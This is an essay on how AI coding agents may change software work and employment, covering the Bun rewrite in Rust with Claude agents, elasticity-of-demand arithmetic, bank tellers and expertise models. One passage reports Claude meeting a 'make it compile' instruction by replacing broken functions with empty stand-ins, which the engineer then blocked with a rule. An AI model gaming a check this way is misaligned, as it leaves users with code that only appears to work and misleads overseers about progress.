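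The first Fortran compiler also had bugs, and its team spent months correcting those that customers reported. Programmers came to trust compilers as they improved. The faults of today's coding agents therefore don't prove that agents can never become a dependable layer.

### The Bun rewrite

A large project in May 2026 shows how an engineer can work when AI agents write nearly all the code. Bun is a set of tools for running and building programs in JavaScript, the main language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did so in 11 days with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

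Sumner was using AI to move Bun to Rust because Rust would leave Bun's programmers fewer decisions to make. Bun often crashed or wasted memory because they had to specify, in each place, when the program should release memory it no longer needed. Rust's compiler handles much of this automatically and catches many of the mistakes.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The project cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. The table shows how the work was divided.

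| Stage | What Sumner did | What Claude did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy | Decided to port everything at once and to keep the old design | – |
| Porting guide | Spent about three hours discussing how to express Zig patterns in Rust, then read the guides over | Wrote the guides, including one on how long each piece of memory stays in use, and reviewed them |
| Trial run | Limited the first attempt to three files | Translated, reviewed and corrected them |
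| Translation | Watched the output and had the instructions changed when agents interfered with each other's files | Translated and reviewed the remaining files |
| Compiler errors | Added a rule against workarounds that needed long excuses | Fixed about 16,000 errors |
| Testing | Checked that the tests were really running | Fixed the code until every test passed |
| Acceptance | Compared much of the old and new code side by side, checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences, and decided to merge | Reviewed every change |

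Sumner rarely corrected the code by hand. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the instructions that produced the code, much as a compiler's author fixes the compiler instead of editing its output. In effect, he was directing Claude to build a translator for one very large program. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and it clearly required more skill than writing a prompt.

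One of Sumner's instructions to Claude was too loose. Rust programs consist of units called crates, and he asked Claude to get all of them to compile. Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The crates would then compile, but those functions would do nothing. Sumner responded with the rule against excuses, which required the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

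The finished version passed Bun's whole test suite, which made about 1.4 million checks on one of the operating systems. It still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Some came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig always ran an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check, whereas Rust removed both the check and the instruction from the version meant for users. Claude also left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded.

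Andrew Kelley leads the Zig project and had fallen out with Sumner. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed" new code. The 19 faults that got past the tests support his objection. "Unreviewed" is too strong, because agents reviewed every change and Sumner read much of the code. But no person read all of it, and nobody could have done so carefully in 11 days.

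The Rust version of Bun works well enough for wide use. Anthropic put it into Claude Code, its coding tool, in June, and Willison confirmed in July that his copy contained the Rust files. Sumner says the rewrite also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. On that estimate, output per engineer rose roughly a hundredfold for this one job, not counting the cost of the agents or the corrections after the merge. But the port didn't take three years of work away from engineers, because Bun's team would never have attempted it by hand. He writes that they would instead have kept fixing the same kinds of bug one at a time.

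Other teams may not manage the same speed. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says a team would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well the attempt will go. Sumner created Bun, so he is much better placed to direct the agents than most people who might want to copy him.

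### Whether a coding agent is another layer

In *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, published in Communications of the ACM, AI and software engineer Siddhartha Rai argues that AI is another layer like the higher-level languages that spared most programmers from managing memory and tuning loops by hand. An AI model can write a standard sorting routine, for example, but someone must still tell it which records to sort, by what property, where to find them and how to present the result. Much of that information is in scattered documents or in the heads of the people who designed the system. Rai therefore expects engineers to supply the context, test the program and fit it into the wider system, while a minority go on writing code by hand.

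O'Reilly agrees, and he continues the series of layers well past compilers. Before Windows, every computer maker needed engineers to write the software that controlled disks, printers and modems. Windows supplied a standard way to use these devices, so most programmers no longer had to know how they worked. Later, WordPress let people build simple websites without programming, but websites grew more complicated and needed more programmers.

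In these precedents, programmers could depend on what the layer did. Coding agents meet the three conditions only in part.

AI coding agents usually take instructions in ordinary language, which leaves much unsaid. Earlier attempts to do without programmers ran into this problem. In Conffab's *Reports of code’s death are greatly exaggerated* (2026), a veteran developer recalls that the simplified languages of the 1980s and later "no-code" tools worked only if somebody specified the task meticulously. That is close to Parnas's view, but the developer says it stopped seeming right in late 2025. Agents can now produce useful programs from descriptions that leave out the steps, by filling the gaps with their own choices, some of which the user would not have made.

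The Bun port largely avoided this difficulty because the old program was a precise specification. When the porting guide didn't cover something, an agent could look at what the Zig code did. Someone who wants new software has no such reference. The port is therefore strong evidence that agents can translate a large program, but much weaker evidence that they can build one from a loose description.

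An agent can also produce different programs from the same request, because language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a small change of wording may still lead to a different design, and no language definition specifies which designs are acceptable. Programmers who use a compiler keep the source and can regenerate the machine instructions whenever they like, but teams that use an agent keep and maintain the generated program, because running the request again might not produce the same one.

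Errors are harder to trace for the same reason. An ordinary compiler can still find mistakes in an agent's code, and tests can show that a result is wrong. Neither shows whether the agent misunderstood the request, made a poor choice about something the request didn't specify, or understood the request but wrote faulty code. In Bun's case, an engineer could compare the new code with the old line by line, which is rarely possible.

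It may also be that nobody has ever understood the generated code. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, calls abstraction "a license to forget" the details underneath. Programmers can safely forget what a compiler does because the people who wrote it understand it and millions of others have tested it. Code that an agent wrote yesterday for one company has neither advantage.

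In a 2026 article quoted by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Mary Shaw and her co-authors, Michael Hilton and George Fairbanks, argue that reading, evaluating and repairing someone else's code now matters more than writing it from scratch. They warn that people who can't do this are like the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who could start the magic but not control it. Fortran users, by contrast, did not need to repair the machine code their compiler produced.

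In *An Abstraction Is Worth a Thousand Vibes*, the software researchers Jan-Philipp Steghöfer and Markus Borg (2026) respond to a claim by Sean Grove of OpenAI that whoever writes the specification is now the programmer. They object to the idea that describing the desired program is now enough. Engineers normally turn requirements into an overall design, divide the design into components, and only then write and test the code. Each stage can reveal a mistake in the one before. Wladawsky-Berger reports that Borg thinks AI tools should work with these intermediate stages rather than go straight from a description to a program.

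Both sides expect people to remain in software work, but they disagree about whether those people can stop looking at the code. On present evidence, they can for a prototype, or where thorough tests define what the program must do, as Bun's tests nearly did. For most other software, an agent is more like a fast colleague whose work needs checking than like a compiler.

That need for checking protects some jobs for now. Less reassuringly, a compiler took over a fixed set of decisions and left all higher-level work to the programmer, while agents also design, test and review. Rai assigned testing to people, but in the Bun project agents found and fixed most of the faults, and Sumner's job was to make sure the process was sound.

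AI tools can also suggest what to build. Matt Godbolt (2025), in *AI coding*, likens AI to the software that took over the drawing of computer chips. Engineers once placed some 3,500 transistors by hand, and the software now lets them design chips with billions. He supports the idea that AI is a new layer but sees a weakness in his comparison, because chip-design software mainly dealt with scale. Before demonstrating a program, he asked Claude to add an impressive feature and suggested tests. Claude instead proposed several features that were more eye-catching. He chose one, a display of the program's memory use, and it was well received.

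Godbolt still decided which suggestion to use, and Sumner still decided that Bun was ready. Rai expects engineers to keep supplying the context "at least in the short term". The second premise of the upward-shift argument, that the tool leaves the higher-level tasks to people, may therefore be true for programmers only for a while.

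## How demand decides whether cheaper work means more jobs or fewer

Coding agents may lead employers to want fewer engineers or more, depending largely on how much more software customers buy as it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

Suppose a tool makes each worker g times as productive. Suppose also that the price of the product equals the cost of the labour in it, and that the elasticity stays constant at e. The effect on employment then follows in three steps:

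1. Each unit takes 1/g as much labour as before, so the price falls to 1/g of its old level.
2. At that price, customers buy g^e times as much.
3. Employment changes by the growth in output divided by the growth in output per worker, which is g^e ÷ g, or g^(e − 1).

| Elasticity (e) | Sales when productivity doubles | Employment when productivity doubles | Employment when productivity rises tenfold |
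| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 10 times |

When the elasticity of demand is exactly 1, the extra sales absorb all the labour that the tool saves. Employment grows if the elasticity is higher and shrinks if it is lower. O'Reilly's twentyfold and fivefold scenarios for programmers correspond to elasticities of about 1.3 and 0.7.

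James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, derives the same rule in *AI and Jobs* (2018). He concludes from it that faster automation does not in itself make job losses more likely. The elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls, and faster productivity growth speeds up the change.

### When the tool costs money and labour is only part of the price

The simple rule makes the outcome for workers look better than it is, because tools cost money. Say a job takes 10 hours at $50 an hour, so the customer pays $500. With a new tool, the job takes 5 hours, or $250 of labour, plus $50 for the tool, so the price falls to $300.

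Each job now needs half the labour, so customers must order twice as many to keep employment level. But the price has fallen by only 40 per cent, so sales would double only if the elasticity of demand were about 1.36 (ln 2 ÷ ln(500/300)). At an elasticity of 1, sales would rise by two-thirds and total hours would fall by a sixth.

The threshold rises further when the price includes other costs. If the customer pays $1,000, half for labour and half for materials and rent, a free tool that halves the labour lowers the price only to $750. Sales would have to double on a 25 per cent price cut to keep the same amount of work, which requires an elasticity of about 2.4. For small improvements, the threshold is roughly 1 divided by labour's share of the price.

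Sellers must also pass the saving on to customers. A firm with little competition might keep charging $500 for the five-hour job, and then customers would have no reason to buy more and employment would halve. But a tool may also improve the product or make new ones possible, and customers may then buy more even at the old price.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen's main evidence is the history of three American industries: cotton textiles from 1810, steel from 1860 and motor vehicles from 1910. In each, productivity rose for about a century, while employment grew for decades and then fell.

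Bessen attributes the reversal to a change in elasticity, using an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit in 1844. People value some uses of a product more than others, and they buy it for every use that is worth more to them than the price. Cloth for a first set of clothes is worth a lot to almost anyone, but people buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap.

An invented example shows how this makes employment rise and then fall. A town has 100 possible uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly between nothing and $10. Labour is the only cost, at $1 an hour, and better looms keep halving the time it takes to make a yard.

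| Hours to make a yard | Price | Yards sold | Total hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | $8 | 20 | 160 |
| 4 | $4 | 60 | 240 |
| 2 | $2 | 80 | 160 |
| 1 | $1 | 90 | 90 |

The first halving triples sales and creates work. By the last halving, the town already has cloth for most of its uses, so sales barely rise and more than two-fifths of the remaining work disappears. The looms improve at the same rate throughout. Bessen proves that the elasticity falls from above 1 to below 1 in this way for several common distributions of values, including the normal and the lognormal (a lopsided curve with a long upper tail).

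To fit the model to real industries, Bessen's longer 2017 paper, *Automation and Jobs*, measures output in yards of cloth, tons of steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. It adds net imports to find what Americans consumed per head, and relates that consumption to output per hour of work. Bessen uses productivity rather than prices because the productivity series are longer and less erratic, and he shows that for cloth and steel the two moved closely together.

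| Industry | Yearly growth in output per hour | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 1.4% (1910–2007) | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. According to Bessen's summary of the research, the average adult had one set of clothing in the early 1800s, and most people had full closets by the mid-twentieth century. After that, further price cuts did little to increase sales. The cotton and synthetic cloth industry employed about 350,000 production workers in 1950 and 16,000 in 2011.

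Imports account for part of that fall. In Bessen's model, productivity growth that outpaced demand explains 71 per cent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 and 80 per cent of those lost in steel. It explains only 35 per cent of the textile jobs lost after 1995, because foreign competition was destroying the American clothing factories that bought the cloth.

The model fits the consumption figures very closely, but this is limited evidence that falling prices drove demand, because productivity rose so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew over the same decades. When Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of the model, the predictions for cotton and steel hardly changed. Rising incomes could therefore explain some of the growth in consumption that he attributes to falling prices. Bessen argues that prices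 changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, income per head rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold.

Bessen also tested the idea on more recent data. If demand for manufactured goods is closer to being satisfied than demand for services, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Between 1984 and 2007, average computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 per cent of jobs a year in manufacturing, and with job growth about 1 per cent a year faster in other industries. This fits his prediction, though the gain outside manufacturing was statistically weak.

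This history is little help in predicting when an industry's jobs will start to decline. Employment in car making peaked nearly a century after textile employment did, and a manager at a growing textile mill could not have predicted the turning point from sales figures.

### What industry totals leave out about a skilled occupation

Bessen counted production workers of every kind, so his totals can't show what happened to workers with any one skill. Suppose a mill has 200 skilled weavers and 800 other workers, and new machines let it sell four times as much cloth. If each yard takes 90 per cent less of the weavers' time and 50 per cent less of the other workers' time, the mill ends up with 80 weavers and 1,600 other workers. Its total workforce has grown by 68 per cent, but it employs 60 per cent fewer weavers.

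Demand must respond more strongly to a price cut to preserve jobs in an occupation than in its industry as a whole, because the occupation's pay is usually a small part of the final price. If designers' pay makes up 10 per cent of the price of a coat, a tool that halves their hours makes the coat at most 5 per cent cheaper. That price cut could not plausibly increase coat sales enough to keep all the designers busy. The manufacturer would also have to want much more design work in each coat, or many more styles.

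For that reason, skilled workers' jobs often depend on the employer's elasticity of demand, not the shopper's. A retailer that commissions software may respond to cheaper development by ordering ten projects it had previously turned down, even if its own customers buy no more groceries. In Bessen's three industries, employment grew for a long time despite large labour savings, but this does not show that the skilled workers in them kept their work.

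### Cash machines, branches and bank tellers

Bank tellers are a useful case because we can follow one occupation through time. A branch of Chemical Bank on Long Island installed the first American cash machine in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The country had about 100,000 machines by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. In a 2011 interview, President Obama cited cash machines as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers.

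But the number of bank tellers grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a University of Michigan case study. The American population grew by about half over the same period, so the number of tellers per person also rose.

The usual explanation is an elasticity argument about bank branches. Cash machines took over much of the routine work of paying out money, so each branch needed fewer tellers. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to win customers. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling and handling customers' problems, a modest shift towards higher-level work.

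Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent. These changes nearly cancel out, so they can explain why teller jobs did not collapse, but not why the number of tellers doubled over four decades. Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper, and partly because the federal and state governments were lifting restrictions on where banks could open them.

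Teller jobs have since declined. The Ford School cites a fall of 15 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and says that banks have been closing branches, largely because customers can now deposit cheques and transfer money on their phones. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* also links the decline to digital banking and mobile apps. According to Brookings, in *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, a 2003 act of Congress helped make it possible to deposit cheques by phone.

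David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, uses the later loss of teller jobs to challenge people who cite the cash machine as reassurance. His essay opens with Vice President J. D. Vance telling an interviewer that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. Oks argues that replacing labour involves much more than automating tasks. The cash machine did some of a teller's tasks while banking still relied on branches, whereas mobile banking let customers do without the branch.

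The employment formula describes only one of the two cases Oks distinguishes, the cash machine, which raised output per teller and made branches cheaper. The phone gave customers a substitute without changing a teller's productivity, and they stopped wanting the teller's service at any price. A forecaster in 2005 who knew the exact elasticity of demand for branches would still have missed the decline.

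The timing fits Oks's account, but it also fits other explanations, such as the bank mergers and cost cuts that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The phone probably caused most of the job losses, because it directly replaces a visit to the bank. For software developers, the equivalent threat would be customers asking an AI system to do a task directly instead of using an application.

### A simulated labour market with AI applicants

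The employment formula assumes that every extra sale needs some human labour. Ibrahim Denis Fofanah of Pace University drops that assumption in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), which simulates a labour market where AI systems apply for whole jobs.

The market starts with 300 people and 25 firms, each with eight positions. In every period, firms decide whether to add or cut positions, and they fill each opening with the cheapest adequate applicant. People find openings slowly, while AI applicants see them all and usually apply to five firms at once. A firm dismisses a person when an adequate AI worker is available and would save more in wages over 12 periods than the dismissal costs. In the main runs, an AI worker costs 70 per cent of a human wage.

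Fofanah ran each version 30 times with and without AI, changing only the elasticity of demand for the firms' products.

| Elasticity | Positions with AI (without AI) | Rise in unemployment, percentage points | Fall in number of people employed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 291 (245) | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 312 (250) | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 349 (263) | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 367 (277) | 0.3 | 0.8 |

At an elasticity of 8, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. At elasticities of 1.5 and 2, people lose jobs, even though the simple formula predicts job growth for any elasticity above 1. Firms expand, but they can give the new positions to AI. In every version, AI ends up with about a third of the jobs, so people keep their work only if the total number of jobs grows enough to offset AI's share.

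Cheaper AI is also better for people in this market. With AI at 70 per cent of the human wage, about 12 fewer people have jobs. With AI at the full human wage, about 28 fewer do, although no firm dismisses anyone. Expensive AI gives firms little reason to expand, but it still fills many of the openings. This finding depends heavily on treating software as a job applicant that never stops applying. A real employer has to decide to buy an AI system, and few would do so if it cost as much as a person and did the job no better.

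A simulation like this can show that a result follows from a set of rules, and which rule matters most. Fofanah can change the elasticity and hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do in a real economy. The 30 runs measure how much luck affects the outcome, but they can't show whether real firms follow the model's rules. Fofanah accepts that the numbers don't apply to any actual market. Wages never change in the model, for instance, so people can't keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. He also didn't test elasticities below 1, which leaves out markets like cotton cloth in 1995.

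The simulation uses elasticities for individual firms. A firm that cuts its price attracts its rivals' customers as well as people new to the market, so it faces a higher elasticity than the market as a whole. An elasticity of 4 may be realistic for one software company but far too high for software in general.

### How much more software people will buy

Recent research on software offers indirect evidence about demand but doesn't measure its price elasticity. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) considers whether software will follow the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases total consumption of it. Cheaper development could make it worth writing programs for a single user or a temporary need. The paper concludes that whether demand will grow more than proportionately is still an empirical question.

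*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) comes closest to estimating how demand responds when software work gets cheaper. American software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output has grown faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year, so the number of developers has kept rising. Bessen calls this an elastic response that has been stable for decades.

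Dividing the growth in output by the growth in productivity gives an apparent elasticity of about 2.3 on the earlier productivity figure and 1.5 on the later one. Both are above 1, but they almost certainly overstate how strongly buyers respond to price, because output also grew as incomes rose and as smartphones and online shopping created new uses for software. If demand would have grown by 5 per cent a year with no fall in price, subtracting that growth lowers the estimates to about 1.05 and 0.7. The 5 per cent is only illustrative, but it shows that Bessen's figures are compatible with an elasticity above or below the threshold of 1.

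Forecasts also depend on how much AI raises developers' productivity, which varies with the measure used. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. By the time developers had autonomous coding agents, AI tools had raised the number of code changes they submitted by a cumulative 180 per cent. The number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and finished releases by 30 per cent, apparently because people still had to do other parts of the work.

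Customers buy finished software, so the release figure is the better one for the formula. If productivity rose by 30 per cent, employment would fall by about 12 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 30 per cent at an elasticity of 2. If productivity rose by 180 per cent, employment at the same elasticities would fall by 40 per cent or nearly triple. The slower stages of software development therefore limit how far AI can reduce or increase employment.

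Evidence from individual companies looks less favourable to developers than Bessen's national totals. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 large firms by comparing those whose software contracts came up for review early with those whose reviews came later. They used this comparison because a scheduled review made it easier to adopt Copilot. A year later, firms that adopted it because of a review were hiring 29 per cent fewer technical workers per quarter, mainly because they took on fewer junior coders. These firms did not lay off more people, and their total technical staff did not measurably change.

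That 29 per cent combines the labour saved on existing work with any extra work the firms took on, so in the first year the saving outweighed the expansion. It doesn't measure demand across the market. As Raymond and Dillon point out, the people these firms didn't hire may have found work at smaller employers. The figure could also understate the job losses across the market, if adopting firms grew by taking business from rivals who then cut jobs. A year is also a short time for customers to think of new things to order.

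Bessen expects demand for software to keep creating jobs for developers in the near future, but warns that demand could become less responsive to lower prices, as it did for cloth. His forecast also assumes that people will still be needed to design new products and check that the software matches the design. If software needed no human labour, higher demand for it would create no jobs for developers.

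## Which tasks are automated, and what that does to pay and entry

Demand largely determines how much work an occupation has, but who can do that work and what it pays depend more on which tasks are automated. An *expert task* is one that needs more training than the average task in the same occupation, so a task can be expert in one job and not in another. In Autor and Thompson's example, proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant.

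*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) turns this idea into a model, whose main result is that pay and employment tend to move in opposite directions. Automating an occupation's simpler tasks raises pay and leaves fewer people qualified for the job, while automating its expert tasks lowers pay and lets more people enter.

### How the model works

The model rests on five assumptions:

1. Tasks form a ladder, from those needing the least training to those needing the most. A worker can do every task up to their own level of expertise and none above it.
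2. Each occupation combines tasks that need training with generic tasks, which anyone can do and machines cannot.
3. Workers must do every task in their occupation that a machine does not do. Someone who lacks the training for one of them produces nothing, so the hardest remaining task decides who can enter.
4. Machines take over the trained tasks from the bottom of the ladder upwards.
5. People choose the best-paid occupation they are qualified for.

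The third assumption is the unusual one, because in many economic models employers can give each task to whoever does it most cheaply. Autor and Thompson argue that splitting up a job is often impractical. For example, professionals file their own travel receipts because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

Suppose surveying a property involves carrying equipment, which anyone can do; measuring the land, which takes six months to learn; and deciding where a disputed boundary runs, which takes four years to learn. If a drone takes over the measuring, surveyors still need four years' training, but each can survey more properties. If software instead decides where boundaries run, anyone with six months' training can do the job.

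In the first case, pay depends on how much demand responds to price. If the drone costs almost nothing and doubles the number of surveys each surveyor completes, total output also doubles, because the number of qualified surveyors is fixed. The price must then fall until customers buy all the surveys. At an elasticity of 2, the price falls to 71 per cent of its old level, and each surveyor brings in 1.41 times as much revenue as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by three-quarters, and each surveyor brings in half as much. If output per worker rises g times and the elasticity is e, revenue per worker changes by a factor of g^(1 − 1/e).

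In the previous section's employment formula, employers could hire as many workers as they wanted at a fixed wage, so a rise in productivity changed the number of jobs. Here the supply of qualified people is fixed, so a rise in productivity changes their pay instead. Both rules have the same threshold, an elasticity of demand of 1, and Autor and Thompson simply assume that the elasticity is higher than that.

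In the second case, newcomers with six months' training push surveyors' pay down towards what the newcomers could earn in other jobs. The occupation grows, but experienced surveyors no longer earn anything extra for their four years of training.

In the model, an occupation's pay rises as machines take over progressively harder tasks, then drops suddenly when they take over the hardest one. Employment jumps at that point, then slowly declines as workers move to occupations that machines have simplified more recently. A long period of rising pay therefore doesn't mean that an occupation is safe.

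### Measuring expertise from job descriptions

To test the model, Autor and Thompson worked out how much expertise thousands of tasks required. They used the wording of job descriptions that the US Department of Labor published in 1977 and 2018.

Their method relies on specialists coining words for things they discuss often and other people rarely mention. A word counts as expert if it is rare in general reading and appears mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because a reader who sees it can guess that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it doesn't qualify because it appears in writing about law, medicine, literature and many other subjects. The word frequencies came from a 1995 guide for teachers, in which "luminance" is nearly a thousand times rarer than "color".

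A task's score is the average score of the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average score of its tasks. Some words for simple things, such as "mop", are uncommon, so Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that American nine- and ten-year-olds know.

The measure is clever but rough. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. One of physicists' tasks, devising procedures for testing materials, scores low because its description uses ordinary words. Across all occupations, however, higher scores go with higher pay. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between occupations, paid about 18 per cent more in 1980 and 36 per cent more in 2018, or about 14 and 18 per cent more after adjusting for workers' education.

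Autor and Thompson compared each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018 using an OpenAI model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task for the same occupation was close enough in meaning, and a 2018 task as added if it had no match in 1977. By this method, filing clerks lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering data into computers, though some people would call that the same task with a new tool.

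In the model, the hardest remaining task determines who can enter an occupation, but the scores measure the average task. A drone that took over surveyors' measuring would change their average score without changing the four years of training they need.

### Results for 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared these task changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. The table shows how an occupation's pay and employment typically changed relative to other occupations.

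| Change in the occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | Up 1.8% | Down 5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | Up 3.3% | Up 14% |

Pay and employment both rise when an occupation gains tasks, because employers want more of its workers. When its tasks come to require more expertise, pay rises but employment falls, as the model predicts. An exposure score doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't measure how hard the remaining tasks are.

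These are averages, and occupations vary widely around them. Changes in expertise account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations, after allowing for the number of tasks and the broad type of work. On their own, they account for about 2 per cent of the differences in employment growth. The results therefore support the mechanism but are a poor guide to future pay or employment in any one occupation.

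Some other factor might have changed both the tasks and the pay. To reduce that risk, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which computers could easily take over because they follow explicit rules. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with a sixth of those that employers added. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks in 1977. Relative to other occupations, pay later fell where the calculation showed a loss of expertise and rose where it showed a gain.

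The employment result is weaker in this test. With all occupations included, there is no detectable link between the predicted change in expertise and employment. The link appears only when Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations whose numbers collapsed: telephone operators and the operators of textile, office and metal-cutting machines. They explain that these occupations break the model's assumption that every job includes simple tasks that machines can't do. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a test of the model, but a forecaster can't know in advance which occupations will break that assumption.

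The test also excludes bank tellers. The AI model that sorted the tasks classed everything tellers did in 1977 as routine, so no tasks were left for calculating a new score. Yet tellers later did more selling and problem-solving, which shows how much a job can change through tasks its old description did not mention.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson illustrate the model with two occupations that involved a lot of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and checked bank statements, while inventory clerks kept stock records and worked out prices. Computers could do much of this work in both jobs. The pay figures below are adjusted for inflation.

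| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | Down 32% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | Up 39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | Up 175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | Down 13% |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less in 2018. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with the discrepancies that were hard to resolve. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks (see the first section) and kept the counting and stocking.

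Saturated demand would explain the accounting clerks' falling numbers at least as well. Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that employers may have needed fewer clerks as each became more productive, because demand for their work was saturated. They rule this out in their model only by assuming an elasticity above 1. They also assume a fixed supply of expertise, which is hard to believe over 38 years. If accounting clerks' pay rose because too few people were qualified, the higher pay should have encouraged more people to qualify. Instead, the number of clerks fell by half a million, which suggests that employers needed fewer of them.

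Saturated demand would not explain the rise in pay so easily, since employers who need fewer workers seldom have to pay them more. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If three clerks earn $10, $13 and $16 an hour, and the lowest-paid one leaves, the average goes from $13 to $14.50. Autor and Thompson could not reliably separate changes in who did a job from changes in what the same kind of worker earned, so the figures don't show how much pay rose for the clerks of 1980 who stayed.

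Inventory clerks are a clearer case. Online shopping created much of the demand for them, but growing demand alone should have raised their pay. Instead, their pay fell while their numbers nearly tripled, so many more people had probably become able to do the job.

This change may not be permanent. Autor and Thompson note that Amazon's stock systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work, and that the company is now trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots. If robots take over the lifting and carrying, warehouse jobs could become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

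### Taxi drivers after satnav and ride-hailing

Most adults can drive, so the taxi driver's expert task was choosing a route. Horse-cab drivers who moved to motor cabs still had the advantage of knowing the streets, but satellite navigation now gives that knowledge to anyone with a phone. In the model, pay should therefore fall and more people should become drivers.

London's licensing rules delayed that change. Drivers of black cabs, the city's traditional taxis, must still pass the Knowledge, a modern version of the street exam that horse cabmen took. It covers about 25,000 streets and usually takes three or four years to prepare for. Minicab drivers do not have to take it, but they may carry only passengers who have booked. That restriction mattered less after Uber came to London in 2012, because its app let people book a minicab almost as quickly as they could hail a black cab.

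The number of licensed black cabs fell by about a third, from about 22,200 in 2013 to about 14,500 in 2024. Satnav and Uber are possible causes, but so is the pandemic, which emptied central London. Cabs have also become more expensive because those newly licensed since 2018 must be capable of running without exhaust emissions. The figures count vehicles rather than drivers and leave out minicabs. The total number of people driving passengers around London could therefore have risen even as the number of black cabs fell, just as the number of cab drivers hardly changed when the number of horse cabs collapsed.

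The effect on drivers' earnings is easier to study in the United States, where Uber reached different cities at different times. In *Drivers of Disruption?*, Berger, Chen and Frey (2017) used census survey data on taxi drivers in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015. They compared the change in hourly earnings in each area after Uber arrived with the change over the same period in areas that did not yet have it, and attributed the difference to Uber.

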